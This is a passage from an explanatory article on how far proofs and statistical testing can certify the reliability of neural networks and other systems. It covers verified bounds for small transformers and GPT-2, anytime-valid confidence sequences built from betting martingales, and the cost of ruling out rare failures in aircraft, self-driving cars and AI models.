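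Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is provably right on certain simple inputs is also right on others. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one more. For the input (5, 9, 40, 12), it is enough to check inputs that contain 40, 12 and at most one of 5 and 9. That leaves no more than 64³ combinations of numbers, about 262,000. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations and certifies an accuracy of 0.953. This bound is below the network's true accuracy because, when the network fails on a simple input, every input that relies on it must be counted as wrong.

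A proof based only on pairs of numbers needs even less compute. To find the minimum of a sum, it has to minimise each term separately, so a variable that appears in both terms can take two values at once, as in interval arithmetic. Suppose the terms are y and z/10 − y, with y and z between 0 and 1. Their sum is z/10, which is never below 0, but the separate minima are 0 and −1. Averaging the second term over z gives 0.05 − y, and moving this average into the first term fixes the problem. The terms become 0.05 and z/10 − 0.05, and their minima add up to 0. With this trick, the proof certifies 0.702 in about 2²¹ operations, compared with only 0.349 in about the same number of operations without it.

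| What the proof goes through | Operations | Certified accuracy | Running best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Pairs, with the trick | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Pairs, with a simplified attention matrix | 2²² | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Combinations of three | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |

The returns on extra compute diminish steeply. Using sixteen times as many operations raises the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.953, but gaining the last 0.046 requires increasing the number of operations by a further factor of about four million.

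The third row costs about twice as much as the second and gives a looser bound. It replaces the matrix of attention scores with its dominant component and makes a pessimistic allowance for the rest. One variant of this strategy certified only 0.284 for about the same cost. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, and spending more did not reliably give a better bound. Only the running best is certain not to fall. Keeping it is safe here, because every number in the table comes from a proof and not from a random sample. (The figures are averages over the 151 networks, so the order of the second and third rows may differ for a particular network.)

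### Why unexplained errors compound

The proofs that use less compute assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. This assumption can be mild. In the matrix of attention scores, the dominant component is about 620 times as large as the next, so dropping the others changes little. But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and simplifying each of those before multiplying takes even less compute. When Gross and colleagues did this, the worst-case combination of the small errors gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy vacuous.

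The real errors mostly cancel. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but if the signs are unknown, a proof must allow for 100. Multiplying out the matrices would show the cancellation, but the proof was supposed to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, which would give much tighter numbers, but they would no longer be sound bounds.

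Error bounds get looser with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calculates the bound after each layer as K times the bound before it, plus the new error the layer adds. K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. The paper derives its proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers with one shared list of features. The bounds are informative within a single layer of one type but vacuous for the full model.

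Part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, and training can reduce this overlap. In a language model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature activity at that neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only 20%.

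Better explanations can also shorten a proof while tightening its bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups' explanations of the same kind of small network, which each looked valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned these explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) seeks a similar reduction in compute for another part of the transformer. Brute force takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights, and the hope is to replace the product with a sum. With a million of each, that would mean about two million steps instead of a trillion.

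### What researchers have certified in language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keep attending most to the same token (a word or piece of a word) when the numbers that represent the input shift slightly. In the first layer of the small version, which has 124 million weights, the method certified 70.2% of cases at about 5 seconds per sample, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.7%. In the second layer, it certified 47.9% at 22 seconds per sample, and the upper limit was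 78.1%. In the second layer of a version with 355 million weights, each sample took about 45 minutes and the gap widened, with 41.1% certified and an upper limit of 90.9%, although the permitted shift was half as large.

By the paper's calibration, those shifts cover at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't extend to replacing even one word. Only the first-layer results are fully proven. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers by a linear function, estimate the error from samples and double the estimate for GPT-2. They searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the bound. Their result for the whole of GPT-2 small is also unproven. The predicted next token stayed ahead of the other leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, but they could certify this against the full vocabulary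 in only 20. Extra compute could help with the second-layer gap, which they attribute mainly to keeping only 128 of 6,144 directions in the linear approximation.

Researchers often interpret a language model through simpler stand-ins for its layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far these stand-ins can differ from the original layers in GPT-2. Attacks gave the lower bound, and repeated queries to a verifier gave the upper bound. Both bounds were higher in later layers, so the growing upper bound was not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its upper bound by about 90%. Each guarantee covers a region around the activity that altered inputs produced in that layer, because verifiers cannot yet carry a whole set of inputs through the full model. The team behind NeuralSAT is also working towards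 large GPT models, with a method called ZonoGPT that Ladner and colleagues list among NeuralSAT's references.

A more theoretical approach replaces the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states for which exact checking methods exist. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one for a transformer with one attention layer. The automaton only approximates the transformer, and fitting it requires the transformer's outputs for all strings up to a chosen length. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion strings of two tokens and over 100 trillion of three. Agarwal and colleagues note that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box faces the same exponential growth.

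### Guarantees that grow in range

Some proofs have no numerical bound to tighten. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts small circuits from transformers and uses a solver to check that a short program exactly matches each circuit on a declared set of inputs. Extra compute can extend such a guarantee to a larger set of inputs.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest safe radius that it can certify for a transformer's robustness. A large enough radius would rule out attacks that swap words for synonyms.

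Extra compute can also extend the range of a proof to longer inputs. Under the compute formulas of Gross and colleagues, going from four numbers to five would take about 80 times as many operations by brute force, but only about 1.6 times as many with the proof by combinations of three. Understanding the network matters more for handling longer inputs than it did for tightening the bound at a fixed length.

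A proof about ordinary software can have this form too. Suppose it shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to a million bytes. More computation might extend the proof to inputs of up to two million bytes.

A proof up to one size stays true even if the attempt at the next size never finishes, so the proven range never shrinks. The proof gives no bound for inputs beyond that range, but it can still cap the overall failure probability. If at most 1% of inputs in real use exceed the proven size, the program crashes with a memory error on at most 1% of all inputs in real use, because every such crash must involve a larger input. The 1% figure has to come from data on real use.

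## Can a tester keep sampling until the bound is good enough?

Most language models are too large for today's verifiers, but anyone who can run a model can test it on random inputs. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random, a judge marks each output as a failure or not, and the tester wants to stop as soon as the upper bound on the failure rate is low enough. Ordinary confidence bounds lose their guarantee when the tester stops this way. Bounds built from fair bets remain valid, but they are looser by an amount that depends on how the tester places the bets.

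### The bound for a fixed number of runs

If a system fails on each run with probability p, independently of the other runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after n clean runs is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3.0 failures in 10,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for any large n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how many clean runs a claim requires. A claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. He stresses that no finite number of clean runs supports a claim that the rate is zero.

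The Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) extends this to tests with failures. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. When failures are rare, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. If the first failure comes on run 10,001, the bound rises from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed Clopper–Pearson intervals for the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They tried two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped. They count it as a shortcoming that more sampling can make the bound worse. It is unsound to fix this by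 keeping the lowest Clopper–Pearson bound so far.

### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and it may be sold only if its rate is below that. A tester who plans 2,995 runs has a 5% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly passing the system. Suppose a tester who has seen one failure by then continues to about 4,740 runs, where the bound for one failure drops below 1 in 1,000. If a second failure has occurred by that point, the tester continues to about 6,290 runs, and so on. The first extension raises the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to 7.6%, and the second raises it to 9.4%. The chance is about 13% for a tester willing to continue through five failures and 100% for one with no limit on runs, because random fluctuations will eventually push the failure count low enough.

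Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers still do it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

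Dividing the 5% among the looks restores the guarantee, as it does when separate teams test one system, provided the tester fixes the number of looks in advance. With the 5% split equally among ten looks, 10,000 clean runs give a bound of 5.3 in 10,000. But the ten looks use up the whole 5%, so a tester who still wants a lower bound after the tenth can't take an eleventh without losing the guarantee.

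### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed tests that let the tester decide after every observation whether to stop. Wald's test compares two specific failure rates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable and 1 in 10,000 is fine. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the good rate to their probability under the bad one. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a failure divides it by 10.

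If the tester passes the system when the ratio reaches 20, a system with the bad rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test lasts. With no failures, the ratio reaches 20 after 3,327 runs, and each failure adds about 2,560 to the number of clean runs needed. The tester stops and rejects the system if the ratio falls to a lower limit. If that limit is 1/20, two failures in the first 1,500 runs are enough for rejection.

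Wald's test decides between two rates chosen beforehand, but a tester who wants the lowest bound the data support needs to rule out many rates. Howard and colleagues note that the simplest way to turn his test into a confidence sequence gives intervals that never shrink to a point, because the test uses only one alternative.

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

The ratio in Wald's test is also the fortune of a gambler who doubts the claim that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each run, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. A clean run multiplies the fortune by 0.9999/0.999, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. Under the claim, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1. The gambler then expects no gain or loss, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

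Mathematicians call a fortune with this property a *martingale*. If the bets are fair or worse than fair, so that the expected fortune after the next bet is at most the current one, it is a *supermartingale*. In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) use the term *test martingale* for a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative. The ban on debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be almost certain to come out ahead, even in a fair game.

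Jean Ville proved in his 1939 thesis that if a fortune starts at 1, never goes negative and changes only through bets that are fair or worse, the chance that it *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose a gambler starts with $1 and goes home on reaching $20. Because the bets are fair or worse, the average amount taken home cannot exceed $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were 6%, those cases alone would bring the average to $1.20. The chance is therefore at most 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how many bets the gambler makes or on any plan for when to stop.

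An *e-value* generalizes such winnings. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the payoff of a ticket that costs 1. A gambler who reinvests each payoff in a new ticket multiplies the e-values together. A tester can combine evidence from successive batches of tests in the same way, even if the results of one batch determined whether the next one took place.

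### From bets to a bound on the failure rate

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds confidence sequences by playing a separate betting game for every candidate rate at the same time. Each game starts with $1 and uses odds that are fair if its candidate is the true rate. When the fortune in a game reaches $20, the tester rules out that candidate. The tester doesn't know which game belongs to the true rate, but the bets in that game are fair, so by Ville's inequality its fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the results after every sample and still have at least a 95% chance of never ruling out the true rate.

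This works for any betting strategy that uses only past results, but the strategy determines how fast the bound falls. Suppose 10,000 runs produce no failures.

One strategy is to bet everything on every run being clean. Against a candidate failure rate p, a fair bet pays 1/(1 − p) per dollar after a clean run and nothing after a failure, so a starting dollar becomes 1/(1 − p)ⁿ after n clean runs. That amount reaches 20 when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the same as the fixed-sample bound. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3.0 in 10,000, and the tester could have checked after every run without weakening it. The first failure loses all the money bet against every candidate rate. Candidates already ruled out stay ruled out, but the bound can never improve again.

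**Spreading the stake evenly over all rates.** Here the gambler divides the dollar evenly among alternative rates q from 0 to 1. After k failures in n runs, money placed on q has grown by the factor

qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The average of the numerator over all q is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which for k = 0 is 1/(n + 1). The total fortune after n clean runs is therefore 1/[(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ]. It reaches 20 at

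p = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n)

which for 10,000 runs is 12.2 in 10,000. The bound is four times looser because most of the dollar backed rates such as 30% or 80%, and 10,000 clean runs made those bets worthless. The dollar performs no better than a hundredth of a cent placed on "no failure ever". In return, the fortune survives failures and the bound can keep improving after them.

This is the *method of mixtures*, which Herbert Robbins and colleagues used from the 1960s to construct confidence sequences. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, describe it without betting terms. The tester keeps every rate under which the data are at least 5% as probable as they are on average over all rates. They note that the guarantee holds for any weights in the average, provided the tester chooses them before seeing the data.

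If the tester bets half the dollar on "no failure ever" and half on the even spread, the first half has to grow to almost $20 by itself, or about 40 times its size. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7, so the bound after 10,000 clean runs is 3.7 in 10,000. The other half-dollar leaves the tester with money to keep betting after a failure.

The table shows the bounds these strategies give, in failures per 10,000 runs, during a test in which the only failure comes on run 10,001. The betting rows show the best bound reached so far.

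| Method | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 10,001 runs | 20,000 runs | 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson (valid at one planned look only) | 29.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| All on "no failure ever" | 29.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Even spread over 0–100% | 98.6 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Half on "no failure ever", half spread over 0–100% | 36.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Half on "no failure ever", half spread over 0–0.1% | 31.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

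A reserve of half a dollar spread over all rates works poorly. After the failure, the bound stays at 3.7 until about run 47,000. In the last row, the spread covers only rates below 1 in 1,000, and the bound starts improving again at about run 25,000. That bound would still be valid if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, though looser than necessary. A tester can therefore use a rough guess at the failure rate to place the bets, and the guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong.

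### The price of looking at any time

If a system never fails during testing, the option to keep sampling can require relatively few extra runs. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure under a fixed plan and 3,687 under the half-and-half strategy, or 23% more.

For failure rates nearer the middle of the range, researchers usually measure how much wider the interval must be when the sample size isn't fixed in advance. Howard and colleagues found that a well-chosen confidence sequence stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold. Shafer and colleagues found a similar factor for a fair coin. At 99% confidence, with the stake spread evenly over all rates, their interval is less than twice as wide as one for a number of tosses fixed in advance, for any number from 100 to 10,000. The factor keeps growing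 without limit, but extremely slowly.

The same even spread made the clean-record bound four times looser, but it only doubled the width of the interval around a middling rate. In both cases, the gambler's fortune has to grow by a larger factor. The clean-record bound rises in proportion to the logarithm of that factor, while the interval's width rises only with the square root of the logarithm.

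Some confidence sequences give much looser bounds on rare failures, even if the tester looks only once. Hoeffding's inequality, a popular basis for them, uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. With a single planned look, it gives a bound of 122 in 10,000 after 10,000 runs without a failure, compared with 3.0 in 10,000 from Clopper–Pearson. Howard and colleagues simulated a 1% event rate and found Hoeffding intervals far too wide. Naively plugging in the measured variance made the intervals too narrow, so they missed the true rate too often.

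A Bayesian upper limit doesn't depend on whether the tester planned to check the results along the way. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 10,000 clean runs give a 95% upper limit of 3.0 in 10,000 either way. But this 95% is an average over systems whose failure rates follow the prior, and a uniform prior implies that half of all systems fail more often than they succeed. For a system with a particular failure rate, a tester who keeps sampling until the limit is low enough can reach a false conclusion more than 5% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues accept the Bayesian answer when the prior expresses real beliefs held before the test, but warn against it when the prior is merely a convenient default.

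### Keeping the lowest bound, and noticing a contradiction

With a confidence sequence, the tester may keep the tightest bounds found so far, because if every interval contains the true rate, their overlap does too. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) credits this observation to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure and then fails 30 of the next 10,000. Under the half-and-half strategy with the wide spread, the first 10,000 runs give an upper bound of 3.7 in 10,000, while all 20,000 runs together give a lower bound of 5.5 in 10,000. No failure rate satisfies both. If the assumptions hold, such a contradiction has at most a 5% chance of appearing at any point in the test. The chance is far smaller in this example, because a system with a constant failure rate would almost never produce such a record. More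 likely, something changed, such as the model, the mix of prompts or the judge.

Pace and Salvan reject the overlap as a way of reporting results because it can be empty. For safety testing, though, an empty overlap is a useful warning, and a tester who reports only the latest interval may miss it. After the 30 failures, the latest interval would look normal. The warning requires a lower bound as well as an upper one, because a tester who tracks only the lowest upper bound would keep reporting 3.7 in 10,000 no matter how many failures followed.

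The most important assumption is that the failure rate stays constant. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the next run has the same chance of failing whatever happened in earlier runs, so the runs don't have to be independent. They also have a version for drawing without replacement from a fixed list, which suits a benchmark with a limited number of questions.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when this assumption holds. Suppose 100 developers each test a system whose failure rate is above the legal limit, and each publishes only if its bound falls below the limit. About five might publish, and all of their bounds would be false. The 5% error rate applies to all the tests developers start, including those they don't publish. Shafer and colleagues similarly argue that when a researcher stops only on reaching a significant result, readers can take that result at face value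 only if they would also have heard about a failure to reach one.

### Stopping a benchmark early

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. Much of this work concerns ordinary accuracy, where failures are common and a few hundred questions are informative.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions. Testing stops when the confidence interval is narrower than a target, which the paper varies from 5 to 15 percentage points. Results from earlier models help predict which questions the new one will get right, and the tester can use these predictions to choose the most informative question at each step. In simulations, no way of choosing questions was always best, and picking them at random was often competitive.

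Their analysis suggests why choosing questions cleverly can make the interval shrink more slowly. If the tester rarely asks a certain question, its answer has to count for a lot to keep the estimate unbiased. The gambler could then lose more than the whole fortune on one surprising answer. To rule out debt, the gambler has to bet less on every question, which slows the shrinking. Bad predictions also slow it, but they don't make the interval invalid.

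*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies the idea to leaderboards, giving each model a range of possible ranks that is valid for all models at all times. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, this settled which models were in the top three after 6.2% of a full evaluation. Ranges designed for a fixed sample lost their validity under continuous monitoring. At a planned look halfway through, the paper's method did at least as well as the fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks. At an early planned look, the fixed-sample method settled more ranks, so it is the better choice for a tester who is certain to look only once, and early. Neither method corrects for models that saw the questions in training.

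### Limiting errors in deployment

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. An automatic checker looks for errors such as wrong doses, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail the check. The system samples five answers to each question, takes the majority answer and measures confidence by the share of samples that agree with it. It releases the answer only if the confidence is high enough.

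To choose a cut-off, the method runs a separate betting game for each of 15 candidates. In each game, it bets against the hypothesis that answers passing that cut-off fail the check at least 5% of the time. If the winnings grow large enough, the method certifies the cut-off. The system then uses the most permissive certified cut-off, or withholds every answer if there is none. Certification requires larger winnings than it would with a single game, because any of the 15 games could certify a cut-off wrongly.

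Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 simulated streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 160 streams in which the kind of question shifted, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning. Of ten methods, only theirs stayed within its guarantee and kept releasing answers in every setting.

But the guarantee is weaker than the contract. It caps the failure rate among released answers at 5% plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. With the theorem's error parameter at 0.05, the main term in the margin is an unspecified constant times about 22 percentage points after 100 released answers, and the same constant times 2.3 points after 10,000. An early cluster of failures could therefore break the contract without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that more confident answers are no more likely to fail, and that the failure rate drifts only by a limited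 amount between resets of the games. It does not cover harms that the checker cannot detect.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies sequential testing to each prompt separately. The system samples answers to one prompt until it certifies that the rate of false or otherwise invalid answers is below a limit, certifies that the rate is above the limit, or runs out of budget. It returns a fresh answer in the first case and abstains in the other two. This gives a guarantee for the user's own question instead of an average over questions, but it takes a lot of computation. Even the bet on "no failure ever" needs 59 clean answers to certify a 5% limit. Mohandas uses a Hoeffding-type bound, which would need about 600 even if the results were checked only once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

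### Certifying whole conversations

A bound on single answers weakens quickly over a conversation. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe falls to 82% after 20 turns and 61% after 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) presents a method meant to slow this decay. The method groups similar conversation states, bounds the risk within each group and of moving between groups, and tracks how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In experiments on six language models, the measured safety was above the certified level, as it should be if the bounds are sound.

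A tester can also avoid the multiplication by treating each conversation as one run. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the half-and-half strategy gives a bound of 3.7 failures per 10,000 conversations, however many turns they contain. The tester can keep sampling for as long as the budget allows. But this bound covers only conversations drawn in the same way as the tests. A bound that holds for every state of the conversation also covers a user who adapts each message to the model's last reply.

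## Why are rare failures so expensive to rule out?

The rarity of a failure adds far more runs to a test than the option to stop at any time, which can add as little as a quarter. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p runs without a failure. A rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs, 1 in a million takes about three million, and 1 in a billion takes about three billion. If each run is an agent task that takes an hour, three million runs would keep 1,000 machines busy for four months.

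Higher confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95% to 99% raises the cost from 3/p to 4.6/p, and 99.9% takes 6.9/p.

Any rule that uses only pass-or-fail results on ordinary inputs needs many runs to rule out rare failures. If a tester declares a failure rate to be at most 1 in a million after only a million clean runs, a system just above that limit still has a 37% chance of passing. Getting by with fewer runs requires more information. Importance sampling provides it by making failures more frequent in a known way. The tester can also use prior knowledge about the system or knowledge of the steps that lead to a failure.

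Even 3/p runs may not be enough, because that figure assumes none fails. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p runs without a failure. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

### Aircraft and cars

A common requirement for critical flight systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

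Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, the 10,000 copies would have to run about three times as long without a failure.

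These figures are for software that responds to ten inputs per second and runs no faster in testing than in flight. Testing takes much less time for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure is 1.3 years for a system that acts once a day and 16 days for one that acts once a month. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because flight control is so different. An AI safeguard that seldom has to act might also need much less testing time, if testers can quickly simulate the situations in which it must act.

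Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the need for long testing either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that show up often first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

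The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Bounding the injury rate takes far fewer miles, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough.

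### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate should expect after t hours without a failure. In their model, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should assign a 50% chance to another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 0.1% chance to another million. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before assigning a 50% chance to a billion more.

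If an observer can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, they must already believe nearly that before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that very strong claims need very strong prior beliefs, and that these beliefs need scientific support of their own. They doubt that a good development process can provide that support. By the same kind of reasoning, if all of a company's first ten products met their reliability targets, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, which is far too low for an aircraft.

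### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have evidence from before the test, such as a verified backup system. To use it in ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor needs a full prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may add assumptions that nobody would defend.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only part of a prior, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

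*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the need for such a formalism to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The designers wanted to claim that its protection software would fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that fair confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

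This shortcut is risky in the worst case. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and says nothing about the other 1%. The worst prior assigns that remaining 1% to the system *always* failing. The probability of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, about ten times the supposedly cautious figure of 1 in 1,000.

A single clean test rules out the system that always fails, so test results and a partial belief work well together. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what the worst prior looks like when the assessor wants confidence in an upper bound. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. If every run is clean, the worst prior has only two points:

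- It puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. Clean runs favour lower rates, so this is the least helpful rate that the belief allows.
- It puts 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. The claim is false there, but only barely, so the test has the hardest time exposing it.

The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. Each clean run multiplies them by 0.99999/0.999, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The number of runs n must therefore satisfy

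9 × (0.99999/0.999)ⁿ ≥ 19

which takes 755 clean runs. The table shows how the answer depends on the initial belief.

| Confidence, before testing, in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed to claim at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |
| No stated belief (rule of three) | 2,995 |

Zhao and colleagues do the same calculation for cars. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million isn't directly comparable, because their 95% is a confidence level, not the probability that this particular car is safe enough.

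### What happens after a failure or an update

One failure can undo the whole argument. In the worked case, the worst prior would then place 90% of its probability on a failure rate of zero instead of 1 in 100,000. A system that never fails could not have produced the failure, so only the bad 10% would fit the record, and no number of further clean runs could support the claim.

The assessor can prevent this by also stating a minimum failure rate, since hardware, for example, is never perfect. With a minimum of 1 in a billion, about 14,560 runs with one failure among them would support the claim, but this number depends heavily on the chosen minimum. Zhao and colleagues use a minimum of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, a test with 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles by their method, even with 90% initial confidence, and 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's.

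Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to updated systems, which matters for AI models that change every few months. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has stated a strong belief about the old version's death rate but only a comparison for the new one.

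### The belief carries much of the conclusion

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that the result depends mostly on the assessor's stated belief. In the worked case, the assessor was already 90% sure of a claim 100 times stronger than the one under test. The 755 runs only raised confidence in the weaker claim from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who had started at 95% would have needed no runs.

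The initial belief would also take a lot of testing to justify. Showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 230,000 runs without a failure. For the cars, it would take about 21 billion miles of driving. So the evidence has to come from other sources, such as proofs about a simple backup system that can stop the car, or the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

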